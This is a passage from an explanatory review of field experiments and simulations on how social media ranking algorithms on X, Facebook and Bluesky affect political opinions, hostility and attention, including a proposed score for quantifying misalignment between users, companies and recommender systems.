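| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
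| Share of priorities that are typically Republican | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved the first three measures by about 5 to 7 percentage points in a conservative direction, while switching it off did not significantly change any of them. The typically Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and the third measure concerns Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

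People who switched the algorithm on ended up with much the same views as those who had used it all along, as we would expect if it had already shifted its regular users' views. But this similarity is only suggestive, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds.

With so many survey questions, a few might show effects by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index by 0.12 SD in the conservative direction, and switching it off moved it by 0.02 SD in the same direction. The published P value implies a plausible range of about −0.03 to 0.06 for that second effect. Seven weeks without the algorithm therefore did not come close to reversing the effect of seven weeks with it.

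The estimated effect of switching on is based on only 1,206 people, so its size is uncertain. For the Zelensky question, for example, the plausible range is 1.8 to 13 points. Republicans and independents seem to have changed most, while Democrats hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. According to Straight Arrow News' *Social media like X changes your politics*, 46 per cent of participants were Democrats and 21 per cent were Republicans.

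Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship, affective polarization or well-being. Someone can become more worried about immigration without changing party or disliking Democrats more.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feeds and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic ones. Liberal posts rose from 32 to 33 per cent and remained about twice as common as conservative ones. Posts from news organizations fell the most, from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent. Posts from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent, and posts from entertainment accounts also became more common.

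Gauthier and colleagues did not ask whether users wanted this selection or whether it left them better informed. Moving people to the right or left isn't misalignment in itself. The fall in news is closer to misalignment, since people who came to X for hard news would get fewer posts from the organizations that report it.

### Why switching off may change so little

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the asymmetry arises because accounts people follow because of the algorithm stay in their feeds after they switch it off. Their data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers also compared what people's chronological feeds showed at the end of the experiment, or would have shown if people had used them. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share of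 posts from conservative accounts in these feeds by 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent. There was no such difference before the experiment.

The evidence on followed accounts is thin. The researchers had it for fewer than 300 people in each of the two groups that started with the chronological feed, so a difference of 3.7 points in the share following any conservative account amounts to about ten people. The estimate of 9 percentage points for their feeds is also rough, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 15.5.

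The asymmetry has other possible explanations. People who had switched away from X's default may care more about controlling what they see, and so may react differently when they lose that control. The researchers adjusted for differences in age, education and other measured traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for personality. People may also keep an opinion after they stop hearing arguments for it, regardless of which accounts they follow. A stronger test would switch the algorithm off for two randomly assigned groups and, in one of them, also hide the accounts that people had followed because of the algorithm.

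The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that the followed accounts explain the asymmetry. The paper itself says only that they help explain it, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

Outside experts generally praised the experiment. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome calls it one of the most rigorous independent experiments on algorithmic feeds. He thinks it shows the effects of amplifying engaging content, which happened to be more conservative in that setting, rather than a political orientation in the algorithm itself. The same kind of ranking might favour the left elsewhere.

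Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra points out that a seven-week experiment can't show the effects of years of exposure. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid adds that X's algorithm keeps changing and that the participants already used X frequently. These are good reasons not to apply the figures to another country or to X today, but they don't cast doubt on the finding that switching on this feed changed some of the participants' opinions in 2023.

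### Raising and lowering exposure to hostility

Switching users between whole feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the ranking of one kind of content on X.

The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. By this definition, about a tenth of the posts that participants saw before the treatment were hostile.

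In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X through a browser took part in the experiment. The researchers' extension changed nothing for the first three days, then rearranged the "For You" feed as it loaded for the next seven. It pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one treatment group, and for the other it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with their politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each treatment had its own control group. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

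| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth when asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 degrees (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger when asked within the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

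Most participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Sadness changed in the same directions as anger, but neither differed significantly in the survey after the experiment.

The two treatments had similar effects on warmth even though one changed exposure much more than the other. A few extra hostile posts may be enough to cause most of the harm, or the inserted posts, which supported the reader's own side, may have been more provocative than the ones the extension removed. The similarity could also easily be due to chance, since both intervals for the final survey almost reach zero and the true effects could be very different.

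Piccardi and colleagues compare their effects to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison helps convey their size, since it implies that feelings have been cooling by about 0.7 degrees a year. But it could mislead readers into thinking that a week of re-ranking undid three years of polarization. The long-term change has lasted, whereas the researchers asked their final questions the day after the treatment ended.

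A company would want to know how much engagement it would lose by making its feed less hostile. The experiment found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a sizeable loss. Participants shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group, which is a fall of more than a third if the difference is real. The 2022 browser-extension experiment, which hid a much broader range of toxic posts, did find that people spent less time on Facebook.

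### Three feeds on Bluesky

A browser extension can only rearrange the posts that X sends or add posts from elsewhere, whereas outsiders can build and run whole feeds on Bluesky. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms like Bluesky give independent researchers direct control over working parts of a live social network, which surveys, browser tools and partnerships with companies have not given them.

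Brady and his colleagues used this opportunity during the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds and surveyed them every week, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological and served as the control. The third, called "diversified extremity", limited the influence of extreme users and of accounts that post very often.

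The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The second figure probably fits outrage better, since Kellogg Insight reports that the feed's amplification of political posts after the election was 57.3 per cent. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If a chronological feed had the same share, that amplification would raise politics from about 25 to 39 per cent of what a person saw.

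People with the engagement-based feed overestimated partisan animosity and also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts. Two accounts of the experiment differ on the direction of the second error. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would mean they thought toxic posts were more acceptable to others than they were. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was.

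The second version is more likely to be right. Both accounts call the result surprising, but it would not be surprising for people who saw more toxicity to conclude that others approved of it. Brady's explanation in Kellogg Insight also fits only the second version. Toxic posts often attract angry replies, and readers who see those replies may conclude that the community objects. If so, an engagement-based feed can both spread hostility and make people overestimate the opposition to it.

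In the simulated studies in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, overestimating how common such posts were was associated with a stronger intention to write them. On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed had no significant effect on what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic or moral and emotional posts, so there was little behaviour to change. Most people may only view extreme content while a small minority writes and promotes it. If so, a two-month experiment with 2,000 people would find little change in behaviour even if the feed strongly affected that minority.

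Compared with the engagement-based feed, the diversified feed made judgements about toxicity more accurate and showed people less toxic and outraged content. Its users also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. This is good evidence against the assumption that people need conflict to enjoy a social network, although a survey of enjoyment doesn't measure how long people will stay.

Why the diversified feed worked is less clear. Kellogg Insight says the algorithm limited extreme users without moderating content. If so, the fall in toxicity is evidence about who produces it. Northwestern says the design also made toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. If that is correct, the design directly caused some of the fall, and the experiment can't show how much came from limiting a few extreme users. The result also may not hold on a more politically mixed platform, because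 Bluesky's users lean left.

### Why the results differ

These experiments took place on platforms that gave politics very different amounts of space. That may explain why they seem to contradict each other when they are all treated as tests of whether "the algorithm" polarizes people.

| Platform | Political share of posts |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | 6.9% for the median user |
| X, 2023, chronological feeds | 46.5% |
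| X, 2024, before the treatment | 32% |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Nearly 25% of all posts |

The definitions of political content differ, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded people with almost no politics in their feeds. Still, Facebook feeds contain far less political material for a new ranking to rearrange than X feeds do.

The direction of the change may also matter. Both Meta experiments took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce exposure to like-minded sources partly because increasing it seemed harder to justify ethically. When Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's algorithm, they found no effect on attitudes, as in the Meta experiments. No experiment has shown how a ranked feed would have affected Facebook users in 2020 who had never had one.

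The direction of the change can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues also took something away, by reducing exposure to hostile posts, and they did find an effect. Their browser extension pushed down hostile posts from any account, whereas a chronological feed still shows hostile posts from accounts the user follows. Leaving a platform removes those posts too, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized.

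An experiment's results also depend on which outcome it measures. Opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader can change with the news, but people often keep the same party for decades. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that temporarily changing one source of information, while all the others stay the same, often has no measurable effect on important attitudes. It describes an internal Facebook study in which even large changes to the algorithm did not affect general ratings of well-being. That study recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead. For example, someone might report seeing three upsetting posts this week long before their overall view of life changed.

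This could explain why X's algorithm changed policy opinions but not affective polarization. It does not explain why Piccardi and colleagues found that feelings about the other party changed within days. Their treatment targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm changed the overall mix of posts, and the share of conservative posts rose by only a few percentage points.

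Longer experiments have not consistently found larger effects. A ten-day experiment on X in 2024 found an effect, while a three-month experiment on Facebook in 2020 did not. A short experiment can detect a reaction that a long one would miss if it surveyed participants only after the reaction had faded. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has since tested alternative rankings for six months, which gives effects more time to fade or slowly grow.

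The effect sizes in these studies conflict less than the headline findings do. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more, though their estimates for some attitudes may have been precise enough to rule out smaller ones. Gauthier and colleagues found effects of about 0.08 to 0.12 SD on opinions, and the effects on warmth in the other X experiment would be about 0.1 SD if warmth ratings have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. An effect of about 0.1 SD could exist on Facebook without contradicting Nyhan and colleagues' bound.

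Small effects can still matter on a platform with tens of millions of users, especially in a close election. But they don't support the claim that changing the feed transforms most people's politics within weeks.

### What assigning individuals leaves out

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so the experiment on like-minded sources included about one in 10,000 of them. A columnist whose angry posts reached 100,000 of those users would have reached about ten participants, not all of them in the treated group. Even if Facebook had hidden her posts from all ten, she would not have noticed and would have had no reason to write differently.

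If Facebook had made the same change for everyone, she might have lost much of her audience. She might then have become calmer, moved to another platform or tried a new way of getting attention, and any of these would have changed what other people saw.

An experiment of this kind can detect changes in the algorithm's model of the user, the user's preferences and whom the user follows. It will almost entirely miss the fourth change that can occur in a feedback loop, which is in what creators produce. Finding no drift in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the platform as a whole isn't drifting.

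Friends also affect each other. Suppose a new feed makes each user 2 degrees colder towards the other party, and having friends on the new feed adds to this because they bring up more quarrels. The addition is 3 degrees if all of a person's friends have the feed and 1.5 degrees if half do.

| Users with the new feed | Cooling among people with the new feed | Cooling among people with the old feed | Measured effect |
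|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2 degrees | 0 degrees | 2 degrees |
| Half, chosen at random | 3.5 degrees | 1.5 degrees | 2 degrees |
| Everyone | 5 degrees | No such people left | Nothing to compare |

The estimate is less than half of the true 5-degree effect of changing the whole platform, whether the experiment has a thousand participants or a hundred million. Adding participants only makes the estimate more precise.

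The error can also go the other way. Users may have enjoyed the diversified feed on Bluesky partly because they could still read lively arguments produced on a platform where most people had other feeds. If everyone used it, the most prolific accounts might post less or leave, and the platform might become either more pleasant or duller. We can't learn which from an experiment that changes only individual feeds.

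Researchers could instead assign whole communities, so that most of a person's friends get the same feed. Creators with mainly local audiences would then have a reason to adapt. But people in the same community tend to resemble each other, so each additional person adds less information. If m is the number of people per community and r is the correlation between them, the effective sample size is:

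number of people / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose an experiment assigned 40 whole towns, with 1,000 participants in each and a modest correlation of 0.05 between outcomes within a town. Its 40,000 participants would provide about as much information as 785 people assigned individually, so it could easily miss an effect of 0.1 SD. Friendships also cross town boundaries, and national politicians would still write for the whole country.

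## Measuring misalignment with simulations

Researchers can simulate the same country twice, once with the old feed and once with a new one, a comparison they can't make with real countries because no two are identical. They can also change every user's feed at once, simulate years of posting, and test rules that no company would risk, such as hiding everything popular. But they have to describe how people behave, and the results are only as good as that description.

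### Building a simulation

Most simulations of social media have the same seven parts. This invented example is simple enough to calculate by hand, ignoring random variation:

1. Agents: there are 10,000 users, and at the start 20 per cent of each user's posts are angry.
2. Network: each user follows 200 others at random.
3. Posting rule: everyone writes one post a day.
4. Ranking rule: an angry post is twice as likely to appear in a follower's feed as any other post.
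5. Updating rule: each day, a user's rate of angry posting moves a tenth of the way towards the share of angry posts in their feed.
6. Outcome measure: the researcher records the share of posts that are angry after 30 days.
7. Comparison run: the researcher runs the program again with all posts equally likely to appear.

On the first day, angry posts make up 33 per cent of the feed, and the share of users' own posts that are angry rises from 20 to about 21 per cent as a result. This makes the next day's feed slightly angrier, and the cycle repeats daily. After 30 days, 67 per cent of all posts are angry, compared with 20 per cent in the comparison run.

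Now suppose that only ten of the 10,000 users get the ranked feed, as in a field experiment. Almost everyone they follow posts as before, so their feeds stay at 33 per cent angry posts, and the share of angry posts among their own rises only to 33 per cent. The effect measured in the experiment would be 13 percentage points, whereas changing the whole platform has an effect of 47.

An audit that compared the ranked feed with a chronological one would also miss the growth, because both feeds draw on the same authors. The share of angry posts in the ranked feed rises from 33 to 80 per cent, but the gap between the two feeds is 13 points both times. If users wanted 15 per cent angry posts throughout, the mismatch with their wishes would have grown from 18 points to 65.

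All these figures depend on the updating rule, which is made up. Much of the disagreement about simulations concerns where such rules come from.

### How contact could polarize people

Echo chambers, where people hear only their own side, are a popular explanation for online polarization. Two rule-based models suggest that contact with outsiders can also polarize people, though the models make opposite assumptions about how one person affects another.

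*How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (Törnberg, 2022) simulates people whose interactions only make them more alike. Someone can adopt another person's characteristic after an interaction, but never choose the opposite (Emerging Scholars Blog, 2022). The simulation varies whether people interact locally or with people further away.

A simplified example with two invented towns shows how this could still divide a country. Each town has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. People copy their neighbours, so one town ends up drinking coffee and the other tea. Drinks now differ between towns but not between parties. Then people go online and meet strangers from the other town. Party is the main thing they know they share with some of these strangers, so they copy those from their own party. If slightly more Democrats than Republicans happen to drink coffee,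 copying within each party can enlarge the difference until coffee is a Democratic drink. The same can happen to music, churches and opinions about schools, until most differences between people line up with party.

Local differences had previously kept the parties from becoming two separate camps. India Education Diary's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* quotes Törnberg's example of Mississippi, where Republicans may resemble the state's Democrats more than they resemble Republicans in Texas. According to the University of Amsterdam's 2022 article of the same title, he prefers to compare the internet to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form and come into conflict.

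The sketch only works if strangers copy along party lines. If they copied each other regardless of party, the whole country would tend towards one drink. A platform that made party less visible might therefore avoid the problem without reducing contact between towns.

Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025), in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, let people react against each other. Everyone belongs to one of two groups and makes a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to wear a mask. At each step, the program picks one person at random and calculates:

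pressure = α × (own group's yes − own group's no) − β × (other group's yes − other group's no)

Each term in brackets is a share of all the person's contacts. The number α measures how strongly the person wants to match their own group, and β measures how strongly they want to differ from the other group. If the pressure is above a threshold δ, the person chooses yes. If it is below −δ, they choose no. Otherwise, they keep their current choice.

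Suppose Rosa, a Republican, has ten contacts. Four of her six Republican contacts wear masks, and so do all four Democrats. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.7, the pressure on her to wear a mask is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.12. If δ is zero, she takes her mask off, even though eight of her ten contacts wear masks and she cares more about matching Republicans than about opposing Democrats.

Nettasinghe and colleagues use the same α and β for a society in which one group makes up 65 per cent of the population. Suppose most people in both groups initially wear masks, and everyone's contacts mirror the population, so that 35 per cent of a minority member's contacts are in their own group and 65 per cent are in the other. The pull towards masks is proportional to 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, and the push away from them to 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455. The push is stronger, so the minority abandons masks while the majority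 keeps them.

The outcome changes if people mostly see their own group. The paper's example multiplies the pull by 0.7 and the push by 0.3, which gives 0.196 and 0.137. The pull is now stronger, so everybody wears a mask. In this society, breaking up echo chambers would cause polarization. But if β is larger than α, there is no consensus to protect, whatever the sizes of the groups, as long as contacts mirror the population.

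The model also suggests how a false picture of other people could become true. If equal numbers of liberals and conservatives drink lattes, but conservatives' feeds mostly show them latte-drinking liberals, some conservatives will give up lattes. Liberals may then drink more, and the feed's picture becomes accurate. A researcher who checked only whether people's beliefs were accurate at the end would find nothing wrong.

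Nettasinghe and colleagues tested the model on networks from two social sites, Facebook and Brightkite. They assigned parties at random and simulated the choices, and the results closely matched their equations. This shows that the equations work on irregular networks, but the test didn't examine whether people follow the rule.

In Törnberg's model, nobody turns against something because the other group likes it, whereas in the model by Nettasinghe and colleagues, two groups that start out the same can't polarize unless people do this. Both models end in a society divided by party, so we can't tell which is right by observing such a society. Researchers could instead test individuals by telling a random half of participants that the other party likes something and seeing whether this makes them like it less.

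### Putting a number on conflicting goals

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for misalignment itself, whereas both polarization models measure division. The score covers any mixture of people, companies and AI systems. It is calculated separately for each "problem area" because two parties may agree on one issue and disagree on another.

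Each agent has one goal per area and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about that area. Each pair of goals gets a conflict value from 0 (compatible) to 1 (incompatible). The score for an area is the average of this product over all pairs of agents:

conflict × √(first agent's weight × second agent's weight)

One of the paper's cases involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. The recommender always tries to maximize the value of the basket. When the customer orders groceries, this suits everyone fairly well. Late at night, it leads the customer to buy clearance holiday items they later regret and return. For household goods, the customer's weight is 0.6, the retailer's 0.7 and the recommender's 1. The customer wants to avoid impulse buying, so their conflict with the recommender is 0.9. That pair contributes 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1) = 0.70.

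| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overall score is the average of the two areas, 0.26. The recommender has the same objective in both columns, so the difference between them comes from what the customer wants. This fits the idea that misalignment is a relation between an objective and a purpose. The score also separates the retailer from its software. Their goals conflict a little even over household goods, perhaps because returned items cost the retailer money.

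The conflict values and weights are the researchers' estimates, so the result mostly reflects their judgement, in a form that others can check. A larger problem is that the score falls as customers are added, even when the recommender treats each one as badly as before. With 100 customers like the first one, the score for household goods drops from 0.42 to 0.02, because most pairs consist of two customers who have no conflict with each other. Averaging only the pairs that contain a customer and the recommender would keep the score at 0.70. Kierans and colleagues note that researchers could change how the formula samples pairs, but advise against it because they want to count all agents equally.

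Another difficulty is that an agent who gives an area no weight adds nothing to that area's score. If a feed has given people a false picture of their neighbours and they haven't noticed, they may not care about the subject, and the score will then show no misalignment. The score is therefore better suited to conflicts that people know about than to the norm misperception that concerns Brady.

Averaging across areas can also hide a serious conflict among minor ones. In the paper's example of a self-driving car and a pedestrian, the eight areas include hitting the pedestrian and failing to keep an appropriate speed. If the two agents' goals conflicted completely in every area, the paper's weights would give a score of 0.70 for hitting the pedestrian but only 0.21 overall, so readers would need the separate scores to see how serious the conflict over hitting the pedestrian was.

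The formula describes a single moment. Researchers could recalculate it every month to look for drift, but they would have to measure everyone's goals again each time.

### A platform populated by language models

Rule-based agents are easy to analyse, but they can't read posts. Generative social simulations use language models to simulate users, so the agents can respond to a post's content. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform this way and tested six proposals for improving it.

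The 500 simulated users were based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. A language model expanded each respondent's characteristics, including age, income, religion, party and interests, into a biography. Each simulation ran for 10,000 steps. At each step, the program picked a user at random. GPT-4o-mini, playing that user, could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something from the user's timeline, or follow someone. The timeline held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers. Posts by strangers were more likely to appear if they had many reposts.

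The first of three patterns was that users overwhelmingly followed members of their own party. The researchers measured this with an index that runs from −1, if every tie is within a group, to +1, if every tie is between groups. The average was −0.84, so about 92 per cent of ties were within a group.

Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. A tenth of the posts got 90 per cent of all reposts.

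The third pattern was that more partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts. This is much weaker evidence than the other two. The average correlation between partisanship and followers was 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg deliberately made their interventions more extreme than a company would accept. The table shows the main effects and the most popular user's average number of followers.

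| Intervention | Most followers | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Much less inequality, but a larger advantage for partisan users |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Very little |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Slightly less segregation and a smaller advantage for partisan users, but slightly more inequality |
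| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Very little |

The fourth intervention, which the researchers call bridging, used software to score each post for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. This is a looser form of bridging than rewarding approval from people who usually disagree, because the score didn't depend on who liked the post. The intervention moved the segregation index from −0.84 to −0.74, so about 87 per cent of ties were still within a group. It also made attention more unequal because a few high-scoring posts got most of the exposure.

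Seeing more posts from the other party made little difference because users kept engaging with their own side. The added exposure led to neither the backlash that can occur in the model of out-group animosity nor the understanding that advocates of diverse feeds hope for.

### Problems that remain without engagement ranking

On Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform, half of every timeline favoured posts with many reposts, which contradicts their conclusion that the problems arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". The chronological version is a better test of that conclusion because nothing in it selected posts for their popularity.

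Users on the chronological platform were just as segregated by party. Attention was still unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, though chance would account for only part of this. If users had handed out the same number of follows and reposts at random, the coefficients would have been about 0.2 and 0.5. The repost figure would be so high because there was only about one repost per post, so many posts would get none.

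If a network without engagement ranking also produces segregation and unequal attention, then ranking can't be their only cause. A company that stopped optimizing for engagement could find its users as divided as before and mistakenly blame its choice of replacement, when part of the problem might lie in features it hadn't thought to change.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that reposting is one such feature. People discover new accounts through reposts by accounts they already follow. If people repost what provokes them, provocative authors gain followers, who then repost those authors to others. Ranking can speed this up, but it can happen without ranking wherever users can repost and follow.

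The result does not show that ranking is harmless. In the same simulation, removing ranking cut the most popular user's following by nearly three quarters. On X, the ranking algorithm changed what people saw and some of their opinions. There is also evidence from real platforms that problems can arise without algorithmic ranking. Mosleh and colleagues found that links to low-quality news got more engagement even on Mastodon, which has a chronological feed.

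The larger advantage for partisan users on the chronological platform is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that extreme posts stand out more against a neutral background. But the advantage was small to begin with, and each version had only five runs, so it would be unwise to expect the same on a real platform.

### An algorithm that helps a group learn

Ranking can also do good in a simulation if the designer gives the algorithm the right information. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* simulates an algorithm that has accurate data on how useful every skill is, and examines how much people should rely on it.

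The simulation has 100 agents, each with 1,000 units of effort. Trying to invent a skill takes 10 units, copying one from a neighbour takes 5, and taking the algorithm's recommendation takes 1. Skills build on each other, so an agent needs one at each level before moving up. About half of all attempted inventions are worthless, and a few are very valuable. At each step, the agent consults the algorithm with probability r and otherwise looks to the neighbour whose skills have the highest total value. Agents try to invent only when they find nothing to copy.

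The more the agents used the algorithm, the more advanced their skills became. But their skills were most valuable when they combined the algorithm with learning from neighbours. When agents had only one neighbour on average, the best r was about 0.7. Agents with more neighbours needed the algorithm less.

Relying on the algorithm all the time was never best, even though it always recommended the most useful skill available at the next level. Each recommendation helps the agent who gets it, but agents who can always copy a skill rarely invent one, so the group has fewer skills to learn later. A more accurate algorithm would not close this gap between individual and social benefit, which is an externality.

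For a similar reason, agents who copied a random neighbour sometimes did better as a group than agents who copied the most successful one. A random neighbour often had nothing new to teach, so the agent had to invent something. The algorithm then spread the best inventions to everyone. This worked only when agents used the algorithm heavily.

The benefits depend on several generous assumptions. The algorithm knows the value of every skill, has no bias, recommends only for the learner's benefit, and takes less effort to use than asking a neighbour. It also never changes in response to its users. If it recommended the most popular skill instead of the most useful one, what everybody learned could depend on early luck, as the success of many songs did in MusicLab. The model is therefore best read as a description of what a well-informed algorithm could do, and of a drawback it would still have.

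### Why a realistic pattern proves little

In all these models, the researchers chose the rules or software that represent people. Checking that choice, called validation, is especially hard when the agents are language models.

A language model prompted to play a religious Republican from Texas may produce a caricature. If simulated Republicans are more uniform than real ones, they will find each other more easily, and the simulation will exaggerate segregation. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the risks of embedded social bias, invented facts, and limited control over the agents.

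Two of their checks help a little. Hiding biographies hardly changed the segregation, so agents were not simply picking people whose profiles matched their own. But the same model wrote the posts, which could be just as stereotyped. The basic results also held when two other language models, from the Llama and DeepSeek families, simulated the users. A quirk of GPT-4o-mini is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the three models may share stereotypes because they were trained on similar text.

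Another difficulty is that different rules can fit the same data. Suppose users in the invented simulation of angry posts also have a temperament, so that each day they move a tenth of the way towards their feed, as before, and a tenth of the way back towards their original 20 per cent.

| Share of posts that are angry | Without temperament | With temperament |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
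| After 5 days | 27% | 26% |
| After 30 days | 67% | 36% |
| In the long run | 100% | 37% |

A researcher with five days of data from a real platform could hardly tell these versions apart, yet one predicts a platform with nothing but anger and the other predicts a moderate rise in anger that soon levels off. Running many versions would at least show how uncertain the forecast is. This is easy in simulations with simple rules, but each run of Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform with 500 language-model users took several hours, which limited how many settings they could try.

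Reproducing a familiar pattern is weak evidence for a simulation if almost any model would produce that pattern. Attention is unequal in so many systems that Larooij and Törnberg themselves describe its typical distribution as a robust regularity. Even the urn model, which doesn't include politics or personalities, often gives one item most of the votes, so producing unequal attention does little to support a simulation.

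The simulated pattern may also be less like real echo chambers than it looks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) review research on echo chambers in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* and find no single accepted definition. Some studies look at who is connected to whom, others at what people see or whom they respond to. On the simulated platform, 92 per cent of ties were within groups, while the median American Facebook user in 2020 got about half of their content from like-minded sources. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first measures connections and the second measures what people see. But a simulation that matches one definition of an echo chamber may not match another.

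### Testing simulations against people

Defenders of simple simulations reply that the simulations are not meant to copy a real platform. Larooij and Törnberg wanted the smallest set of features that could produce the known problems, and they present their findings as a starting point. This is a fair defence of the claim that reposting and following *could* be enough to divide people, but it doesn't support claims about how much a particular reform would help. They suggest treating their results as upper limits because they tested such extreme interventions, but the results are upper limits only if real people respond no more strongly than the simulated ones. If language models are more loyal to their assigned party than people are, exposure to the other side could work better in reality than in the simulation.

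Another reply is that a rough simulation can still save money. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes comparing several interventions on simulated users before testing any on people, because browser extensions are expensive to build and companies increasingly restrict access to their platforms. Suppose researchers have 20 ideas, of which four would work, and a simulation classifies each idea correctly 70 per cent of the time. It would select about eight ideas for human testing, and about three of those would work. The researchers would run fewer than half as many experiments and probably miss one good idea. A simulation this inaccurate would still help them choose which ideas to test, but its results alone would not justify changing a platform.

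The most direct way to validate a simulation is to ask real and simulated people the same question. El and Zou did this in 2025 for their sales pitches, and real people favoured the trained Llama model's pitches about as often as the simulated customers did. But this test concerned a single choice between two texts. A social network involves thousands of choices that affect each other, and a small error in each could build up.

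Researchers can also include human participants in simulations. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) recommends artificial platforms with paid, consenting participants, such as Cornell's Truman platform, and notes that language models could make these more lifelike. Participants could then use a feed among simulated accounts, and researchers could compare their replies with what the model would have written in their place. Such platforms are expensive to build and maintain, and the paper suggests that social media companies could help pay for them.

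A harder test would be to simulate a past field experiment and see whether the results match. The two versions of the invented simulation barely differ after five days across the whole platform, but differ clearly in an experiment on a few users. After 30 days, users with the ranked feed would be 13 points angrier than the others in the version without temperament, and 7 points angrier in the version with it. So although an experiment on individuals can't measure the effect of changing a whole platform, it can help researchers choose the updating rule they need to estimate that effect.

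A comparison of simulations with real experiments could start with the chronological feed. Facebook users who switched to one in 2020 saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends, while the simulated chronological platform gave partisan users a larger advantage. Both findings may be right, because the simulation changed the feed for everyone and measured followers and reposts rather than what users saw. Giving the chronological feed to only a few simulated users and recording what they saw would allow a proper comparison. The language model's training data should not include reports of the real experiment, or the model might reproduce the published result.

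## Ranking and regulating for social goals

To act on the results of simulations and experiments, a company must change how its software ranks posts. It can add a new factor to the score used for ranking, replace the score, or limit how the score is used. Researchers have tried all three, and each can cause its own harms.

### Ranking by what people say they want

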